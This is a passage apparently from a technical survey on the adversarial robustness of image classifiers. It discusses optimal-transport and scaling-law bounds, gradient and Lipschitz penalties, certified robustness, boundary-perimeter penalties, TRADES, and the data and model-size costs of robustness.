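*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* applies the optimal-transport limit, explained earlier, to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. The classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. The calculation finds all pairs of images, one from each class, that are at most 2ε apart, then finds the largest set of these pairs in which no image appears twice. An attacker can force any classifier to make at least one mistake on each pair in that set.

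For ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks fell short of this limit, and the gap widened as the budget increased. Training stopped working beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were further apart, and it took a much larger budget to bring the limit down to the accuracy of random guessing. For ℓ∞ attacks, the limit was 100% at almost every budget, because hardly any images from different classes were close enough to pair up.

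The limit is exact for the images in the calculation but can be far too high for new ones. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means 4σ apart, no classifier can beat guessing at an ℓ2 budget of 2σ. But in 3,072 dimensions, two randomly drawn points are typically about 78σ apart, so a calculation on 2,000 samples from each class would find no pairs within 4σ and put the limit at 100% instead of 50%.

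*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) deals with this by replacing each image with a narrow Gaussian distribution. This gives useful limits at larger budgets, but they depend on the width chosen for the Gaussians. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, calculated a similar limit for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, and again found a gap at larger budgets.

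When there are more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images an attacker can make identical is not enough to calculate the lowest possible error. Suppose three equally likely images belong to different classes. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the classifier can be right only a third of the time. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) records every such group of overlapping images and finds the lowest possible error with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The gap between adversarially trained classifiers and the limit was much larger than with two classes.

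### A ceiling from scaling laws and human judgement

Instead of asking what any classifier could do, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far present training methods would get with unlimited resources. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula to the results. With P parameters and N training examples, its basic form is

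$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B}{N^{b}} + E$$

where the other letters are fitted constants. The two fractions vanish as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Better synthetic images lower E. For perfect ones, two versions of the formula put it at 0.48 and 0.52, and the researchers converted the first figure to an accuracy of about 90% under attack.

This is a long extrapolation. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their largest training run. Different ways of fitting the data already give different predictions at 10²⁵ operations, where the predicted loss for one set of synthetic images ranges from 0.50 to 0.63. A new training method or network design could also follow a different curve.

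Their best network reached 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time, and 93.7% on unaltered images. AutoAttack is the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Three members of the research team then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming people would recognise all the other attacked images, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit for networks.

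The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. About 39% of the invalid images seemed to show an object from another class and misled most human labellers in the same way as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The close match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. The attacks targeted the network, not the people, so 90.5% does not measure how robust human vision is. Three labellers from the same team are a very small sample, and the assumption that people would recognise the remaining 7,371 images favours the human score.

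This ceiling also uses a different rule from the concentration estimates. AutoAttack counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label, even when the attack has changed what the image shows. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that gave the new label would be right. A ceiling of 94% under one rule is therefore compatible with a ceiling of 90% under the other.

Progress on the standard test has slowed. The 2018 network scored 47% against a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy was probably lower. The best result was about 66% in 2021, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, such as DiffPure, have not clearly done better in the tests described earlier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* still treated the problem as unsolved in March 2026.

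### Why trained classifiers fall short

Part of the gap between estimated maximum robustness and the robustness of real networks exists because some estimates of the maximum are unrealistically high. The 94% estimate for CIFAR-10 allows for a classifier that makes all its errors in one region chosen to keep robustness high. Requiring the errors to resemble those of real networks lowered the estimate to 82%. The best network of 2021 was still 16 percentage points below this estimate, which the search method probably made too low.

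Ambiguous images explain little of the remaining error. Zhang and Evans let one robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% on all the images to 60.4% on those it answered. If it had got all the ambiguous images wrong, the second figure would have been 60.7%. The network therefore failed on most of the ambiguous images, but they made up only a small fraction of its failures.

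The choice of norm explains more. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is meant to leave an image's true class unchanged, but sometimes it doesn't. The resulting invalid images account for 727 of the 2,629 failures, or 28%. The team counted the other 1,902 as still showing the right object because either one person identified it confidently or at least two of four labellers, including the AI model GPT-4, identified it. So the network lost about 19 of the 26 percentage points on images it should have been able to recognise.

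The invalid images also suggest that the transport ceiling of 100% for ℓ∞ attacks is too high. That calculation finds a conflict only if the sample contains two images close enough to merge, but an attack can turn a horse into something else even if the sample has no image that close to it.

Training methods must account for much of the remaining gap. The networks in the transport study fell short of the limit on the same training images used to calculate it, so a lack of data can't explain the shortfall. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the previous record-holder was too large for its computing budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same computation, scored about a point higher.

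More and better data also help. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%, compared with 70.7% for the previous best network, which was also trained on real images. In the fitted formula, replacing good synthetic images with perfect ones lowers the remaining loss from about 0.55 to about 0.5. But even with unlimited perfect data, the formula predicts that current methods would need an impractical amount of computation to match people.

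The share of failures due to the norm may grow as classifiers improve. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations designed on a robust network mislead people far more often than those designed on an ordinary one. Attacks on a better classifier could therefore produce more invalid images than the 727 found here, which would lower the highest attainable score on the standard test.

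## Training penalties that limit a classifier's sensitivity

The estimated upper limits on robustness leave plenty of room for better training. One approach is to penalise a classifier for being sensitive to its input, much as the penalties on VAEs make an encoder less sensitive. For a linear classifier, such a penalty is exactly equivalent to training on the worst perturbation. For a neural network, a penalty on the gradients is only approximately equivalent, but a penalty on the decision boundary again gives an exact result.

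### The linear case

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear classifier f(x) = wᵀx + b. Its margin on an image is y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does the most damage by moving every pixel the full distance ε in the direction that hurts. Pixel i then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

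where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.1, weights (1, −2, 0.5) and y = +1, the attacker changes the three pixels by −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. The margin falls by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.35, whatever the image.

An attacker who changes every input value by 0.1 can lower the margin of a classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 by about 3.07, even though the small weights make it look insensitive. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by only 0.055.

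For an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of w replaces ‖w‖₁. In general, the attacker's norm determines a "dual norm" for the weights, which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. Adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss is similar but not identical. Suppose the loss is max(0, 1 − margin) and an image has a margin of 2. Lowering that margin by 0.35 leaves the loss at zero, so the image has no effect on the weights in adversarial training, whereas an added penalty would keep shrinking them.

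Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a similar identity for linear regression. If the attacker can move the inputs by a root-mean-square ℓ∞ distance of s, the worst root-mean-square error is the ordinary one plus s‖w‖₁. With the three weights above, an ordinary error of 0.5 and s = 0.1, it is 0.85. (The paper leaves out a square when it defines the attacker's budget, and without the square the worst error would be infinite.)

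### Gradient penalties

A network has no single vector of weights, but over a short enough distance it behaves almost like a linear function whose weights are its gradient. If ℓ(x) is the loss on an image, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*$$

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. Training on the right-hand side adds a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the ℓ2 version is the same as double backpropagation, a method that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images corresponds to a penalty with half the weight, ε/2. In their experiments, gradient penalties also helped against attacks that take many steps.

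The same formula may explain why networks are often easier to attack at higher resolution. Before training, a neuron that reads m pixel values usually has weights of about 1/√m, which keeps its output the same size for any m. The absolute weights then add up to about √m. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 colour images multiplies m by 49, so a fixed ℓ∞ budget has seven times the effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that most standard designs have this problem before training. In their tests, it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation reduced and eventually removed it. This explanation attributes the vulnerability to the classifiers, whereas the proofs by Gilmer and colleagues and by Shafahi and colleagues rest on assumptions about the data.

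The approximation fails when the gradient changes within the attacker's budget. Suppose the margin is 2 − 10 max(0, x − 0.05) for a single input x. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the approximation predicts no change in the margin, but increasing x by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.5.

The loss can also be almost flat while the margin falls steeply. With several classes, the margin is the lead of the right class over its closest rival. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a CIFAR-10 photograph on which ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. If the margin drops at a constant rate and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the loss gradient at the photograph implies a rise in loss of about 0.0004 under the attack, but the actual rise is 0.69. A penalty on the gradient of this loss would therefore be very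 small at the photograph, while a penalty on the gradient of the margin would be large.

Chu (2026) notes in *Concave Certificates* that a gradient estimate is accurate only as the perturbation budget approaches zero and is not an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated for the small perturbations they tested. But they also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, so a penalty that works on training images may be less effective on new ones.

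### Lipschitz constraints and what they certify

A Lipschitz constraint limits sensitivity everywhere, not just at the training images. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the vector of class scores, with ℓ2 distances for both images and scores, and let M(x) be the lead of the top score over the runner-up. The smallest change that closes this lead lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, which moves the score vector by M/√2. The distance from the image to the decision boundary is therefore at least

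$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If both distances use ℓ∞ instead, the factor √2 becomes 2. For a lead of 0.6 and L = 3, the guaranteed distance is 0.14 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* shows that this guarantee can't be improved using L alone, because some function with the same L and the same lead changes its prediction at exactly that distance. The certificate requires only the scores and L, so Brau and colleagues need just one run of the network to certify that a prediction is stable, though it may still be wrong.

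*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) constructs a worst-case function that moves the two leading scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. A real network may be much less sensitive around a given image, in which case the true distance is longer than the certified one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that adversarial training offers no formal guarantee of this kind.

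A large lead gives little protection unless the classifier's Lipschitz constant L is also small. On the photograph where ResNet-56 lost its lead of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, a network with L = 1 had a certified distance of 0.24, even though its lead, by the formula, was only about 0.34.

Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the layers' Lipschitz constants to bound the constant of the whole network. This bound is very loose because a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, if the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, and the second multiplies them by 0.5 and 3, the product of the constants is 9, but the two layers together multiply every input by 1.5.

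Designers therefore build networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One method penalises the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix for each weight matrix W, which pushes the singular values of W towards 1. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on this penalty changes a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. Only a few steps are practical during training, so the constraint holds only approximately. Other methods satisfy it exactly, either by computing W from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix, or by using an optimiser that keeps W within the set of allowed matrices.

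A network constrained to L = 1 can still have tiny leads, which certify only tiny distances, so training also has to reward large leads. For example, if the goal is to certify a distance of 0.25 with L = 1, the loss can penalise every image on which the right class leads by less than 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35.

Randomised smoothing creates a similar constraint without changing the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and takes a vote. If the top class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the certified ℓ2 distance is

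$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

For σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, this is 0.64. The probit function Φ⁻¹ appears here, as in the margin that Camuto and colleagues derived for VAEs, because a flat boundary is the worst case for Gaussian noise. The guarantee is only probabilistic because the shares come from a limited number of noisy copies, and running the classifier on all of them makes the method slow.

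Brau and colleagues describe two further difficulties. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply the input by itself, and no transformer has yet matched the certified distances of convolutional networks. Software can also issue false certificates. One program certified 98.4% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more than the remaining 1.6%. A common cause is a method that approaches the largest singular value from below, and so can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. If the true constant is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, every certified distance is 25% too long.

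### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray found an exact penalty by looking at where a classifier changes its answer, not at how fast its scores change. With two classes, an attacker with budget ε succeeds on an input in two cases: the classifier is already wrong, or it is right but gives the other label somewhere within ε. If R(f) is the ordinary error rate and R_ε(f) the error rate under attack, then

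$$R_\varepsilon(f) = R(f) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(f)$$

where ε Per_ε(f) is the share of inputs in the second case. If a classifier gets 5% of images wrong and another 8% are right but within reach of the boundary, its error rate under attack is 13%.

Per_ε behaves like the length of the boundary, or its perimeter. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the classifier is always right and ε = 0.01. With a straight boundary down the middle, 2% of the points lie within ε of the boundary. If the two classes form an 8 × 8 chessboard pattern, 26% do.

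Bungert and colleagues call this perimeter nonlocal because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary. If the gap between the classes is wider than 2ε, a boundary down the middle of the gap adds no penalty, however long it is. A single wrongly labelled point has no boundary length in the ordinary sense, but the penalty counts every correctly classified input within ε of it.

The identity holds for any distance measure and any two-class classifier. However, it concerns the error rate, while networks are trained on a smoother loss. Bungert and colleagues show that letting the classifier output scores between 0 and 1, instead of one of two labels, makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Applying a threshold to a solution's scores then gives an optimal classifier. This result assumes that the classifier can be any function, and optimizing a network's weights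 is still a non-convex problem.

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, showed that as the budget shrinks to zero, the nonlocal perimeter converges to an ordinary perimeter, weighted so that the boundary counts for more where the data are denser. If several classifiers are equally accurate, adversarial training in this limit approaches one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

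Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer. As the network and dataset grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, the solutions approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and also balances two penalties. The first is the average dual norm of the classifier's gradients, which is the gradient penalty again, and the second measures the network's complexity. For a linear classifier and ℓ∞ attacks, the first penalty is ‖w‖₁.

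They tested the idea on artificial data with a region where more than one boundary achieves the best accuracy. Ordinary training produced a wavy boundary there, while adversarial training and an explicit boundary penalty both produced a short one that ran mostly parallel to the axes. The two methods also performed similarly on CIFAR-10, though the explicit penalty was slightly more accurate under attack. The theorem covers the explicit penalty, which matches adversarial training exactly only for certain losses, so these tests are the main evidence that the result extends to adversarial training with other losses.

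### How far the boundary moves

Shortening the boundary usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because the boundary has to leave its best position. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* that it moves by a distance of at most order √ε in general, and at most order ε if the best boundary is smooth.

Two simplified examples explain the rates. In the first, the best boundary is a circle of radius 1, and the more likely label's lead at any point equals the distance from that boundary. Shrinking the circle by s reduces the penalty by 2πεs and adds about πs² in errors, so the best choice is s = ε. In the second, the best boundary has a sharp corner, which the classifier rounds off over a distance r. This reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to εr, while the added errors grow only like r³, because the area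 cut off is proportional to r² and the more likely label's lead within it is at most about r. The best r is therefore proportional to √ε.

The earlier rate was ε^(1/(m+2)), where m is the input dimension. For ε = 0.01 and m = 10, this is 0.68, compared with 0.1 for √ε. For m = 3,072, it is almost 1. But the new rates leave out constants that still depend on the dimension. In the smooth case, the constant can grow in proportion to m, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for images unless the budget is tiny.

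The theorem also assumes that data occur everywhere and that one label clearly overtakes the other at the boundary. The first condition probably fails for photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of possible images. The version for a finite dataset is even further from practice, because with ten input dimensions and ε = 0.1 it requires on the order of 10¹⁵ examples, before counting constants.

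Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use a similar calculation to show which details of a boundary are worth keeping. If the probabilities change at a steady rate, then in a stripe of width h where the more likely label differs from the one on either side, that label's lead is about h. Ignoring the stripe adds about h² to the error rate, while keeping it exposes a share of about ε of inputs to attack. A robust classifier should therefore ignore stripes narrower than about √ε, which is about 0.1 for a budget of 0.01 if the constants are close to 1.

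### How small the penalty can get

The isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on this penalty. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem concerns all points near the boundary, whereas the perimeter includes only those the classifier gets right. But every point near the boundary is either already misclassified or vulnerable to attack, so the error rate under attack is at least the share of all points that lie near the boundary.

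When the labels are noisy, even the most accurate classifier makes many errors, and these can hide the effect of the boundary. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract that classifier's error rate. Let E₀ be the extra error without an attack, E_ε the extra error under attack, and B_ε the share of all points within ε of the boundary. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_0 + B_\varepsilon\right) \le E_\varepsilon \le E_0 + B_\varepsilon$$

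The factor of ½ arises because the classifier is right at least half the time where it gives the more likely label, so the perimeter counts at least half of the nearby points there. The perimeter may count fewer where the classifier gives the less likely label, but E₀ makes up the difference.

Now suppose the codes are Gaussian, the attacker can move a code by η, and the classifier puts half of the codes in each class. By the isoperimetric inequality, the share of codes within η of the boundary is at least

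$$2\Phi(\eta) - 1 \approx 0.8\,\eta$$

for small η. At η = 0.1 this is 7.97%, so no training method can bring such a classifier's error rate under latent attacks of that size below about 8%. A perimeter penalty can push the boundary towards this minimum, which a flat boundary through the centre reaches, but it cannot go lower. Certificates face the same limit. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L_g, no valid method can certify more than about 92% of the generated images at a distance of 0.1 L_g.

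Making the classes unequal reduces the error rate under attack only slightly. If the true boundary is flat and passes through the centre, shifting the classifier's boundary by 0.1 lowers that rate from 7.97% to 7.93%, but the classifier then gets 4% of codes wrong without any attack.

### Goals for training

The bound of Fawzi and colleagues favours classifiers with nearly linear boundaries in latent space and few disconnected regions. Both properties keep the perimeter small. If one class occupies the middle half of the codes, between two parallel flat boundaries, the other class splits into two pieces. About 1.27η of the codes are then within η of a boundary, 59% more than with a single flat boundary. Dividing latent space into a high-dimensional checkerboard puts far more codes near a boundary, as the earlier example showed.

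Neither goal should be pursued without limit. If sevens with and without a crossbar occupy separate regions of latent space, a classifier that merges the two regions would mislabel whatever lies between them. The calculation by Zhang and colleagues suggests a compromise, in which the classifier keeps wide regions and removes narrow ones that add little accuracy.

Ordinary adversarial training serves these goals only indirectly, because it penalises the boundary in image space, and much of that boundary may lie near images that the generator never produces. Penalising the latent boundary would mean training on perturbed codes. The adversarial training by Jalal and colleagues comes close to this by searching for pairs of codes with different labels. It improved accuracy under attack on MNIST, but accuracy does not show whether the latent boundaries became straighter or the regions fewer.

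The most direct evidence is that the adversarially trained Wide ResNet had 20% higher latent robustness on generated CIFAR-10 images than the standard version. This result covers one network and one generator, and Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the shape of the network's boundaries or count its regions. A theorem links a small perimeter to robustness, but these experiments do not show whether training can produce nearly linear latent boundaries, or how much accuracy a classifier would lose by having them.

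## What robustness costs in accuracy, data, model size and computation

Training a classifier to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. Researchers disagree about whether the ten-point loss is unavoidable. Robust classifiers also need more data, more parameters and more computation, and a shortage of any of these can reduce accuracy in a way that looks unavoidable.

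### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task on which no amount of data removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean a·y and standard deviation 1, where a is small.

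Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and a = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. The average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the other class, which moves the mean to −0.03y and makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is much safer because the attacker would have to change it by 1 to reach zero.

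With p = 95%, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack. A more accurate classifier has to let the weak features overrule the strong one, and this makes it vulnerable. If its ordinary error rate is R, its accuracy under any budget of at least 2a is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,R$$

For an error rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. The reasoning is as follows:

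1. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class with a wrong strong feature.
2. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it can be right about the attacked input only if it is wrong about the unaltered one.
3. Unaltered inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with an error rate of 1% can be wrong about at most a fifth of them.
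4. It can therefore be right about at most a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct strong feature, which is 19% of all inputs. Making its errors on other inputs would help it even less.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Training only on features that correlated fairly well with the label produced a robust classifier without adversarial training. Adding weaker features made it more accurate but less robust.

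### Distances between real classes

Yang and colleagues argue that image datasets differ from this task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
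| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. If all images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest image is right about every image and robust to any perturbation shorter than r. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

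This conclusion is too strong, because building the ideal classifier requires knowing every possible image in each class. As with the transport limit, measurements on a sample can miss a conflict between the classes. For example, in the task by Tsipras and colleagues with 3,072 weak features, a = 0.054 and 50,000 examples, the closest two examples with different labels would typically be about 3.8 apart. That is 35 times the budget of 0.108 at which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full classes may lie closer together than the samples, but they expect images that close to be too rare to matter.

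Their measurements do refute one simple explanation, that the images in these datasets are too close together for robust classification.

### Choosing a compromise with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that a developer can adjust. They start from the same split that leads to the perimeter penalty, between ordinary errors and correct answers within reach of the boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives the second part its own weight β:

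$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss and D measures how much the predicted probabilities change, usually as a KL divergence. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph probabilities of 90% for cat and 10% for dog, and the attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, and with β = 6 it is 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence.

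The table shows how β affected a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| β | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness sacrifice little accuracy on unattacked inputs. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of accuracy under attack and loses 3.4 points without one, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and loses 5.3. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.1, accuracy without an attack fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β.

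Other networks can improve on the figures in the table. A larger network trained with β = 6 reached 84.9% accuracy without an attack and 56.6% under one. It was more robust than the networks in the last two rows, and also more accurate without an attack than the one in the last row. Better data have since raised both figures much further.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

In tests by Yang and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images, but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of a TRADES network from 58.1% to 63.2% under attack and from 91.8% to 93.5% without an attack. However, it made the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network slightly less robust.

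Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that such a gap can result from too few examples. In their model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in m dimensions with opposite means. The mean vector has length √m, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order m^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. For ℓ∞ budgets up to ¼ that are not too small, the number of examples needed for robustness satisfies

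$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt m}{\log m} \;\le\; N \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt m$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm.

When m = 10,000, the means have entries of +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate, a linear classifier can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 coordinates, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 reduces accuracy to just under half, because the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, in which the noise doesn't cancel out. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and raises accuracy under the same attack above 99.9%.

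Needing four examples instead of one is a small increase, but the ratio grows with √m and also depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to one of these values removes a small perturbation completely, and needs no more examples than an ordinary classifier. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve there. Adding such a rounding step reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST.

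### Unlabelled and generated images

The additional examples need not have labels. The second term of TRADES compares two predictions without using the label y, so it can be computed on any relevant image. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trained a robust classifier on both sets. They proved that in the Gaussian model this method needs only as many true labels as ordinary learning does. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reaches a similar result for the same model.

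Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 extra images to train a CIFAR-10 network that was 62.5% accurate under attack, compared with 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network. Accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. On SVHN, using the true labels of 531,000 extra images instead of predicted labels added at most one percentage point of accuracy. But the extra images have to be relevant. In the Gaussian model, if only half of them are, the method needs twice as many relevant images and so four times as many in total.

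Generated images have since taken over this role. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million of them. On unaltered images, it was about as accurate as the ordinarily trained network in the tests by Yang and colleagues. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses a diffusion model's internal representations to guide the classifier, and reports that this improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both with and without an attack.

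These results show that much of the accuracy lost in 2019 was avoidable, but more data may not always close the gap between robust and ordinary models. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when images were plentiful. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data widens the gap in some cases.

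### The law of robustness

More training examples can require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke proved a precise version of this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose the labels contain noise, and let σ² be the average variance that the inputs cannot explain. A model whose mean squared error on the training set is below σ² has fitted some of the noise. If the error is at least t below σ², then with high probability the model's Lipschitz constant satisfies

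$$L \;\gtrsim\; t\,\sqrt{\frac{Nm}{P}}$$

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The parameters must not be extremely large, and the inputs must satisfy an isoperimetry assumption, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states as

$$\Pr\big(|F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F]| \ge s\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{m s^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for every bounded function F with Lipschitz constant L and every s ≥ 0. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy this, as do Gaussian points scaled to a typical length of about 1.

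The proof compares how hard it is for one smooth function to fit the noise with how many functions the model can represent:

1. By the isoperimetry assumption, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on the data. It typically varies by only about L/√m.
2. To fit the noise, these small variations must line up with N random errors in the labels. For a function fixed in advance, the probability of this is roughly exp(−Nmt²/L²).
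3. A model with P parameters can represent about e^P noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if P is at least about Nmt²/L², which rearranges to the law.

CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images and m = 3,072 values per image. With t = 1 and ignoring constant factors, a model with 10 million parameters must have L ≥ 3.9, and getting L near 1 requires about 150 million parameters. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about N parameters, so requiring smoothness multiplies the number of parameters needed by roughly m.

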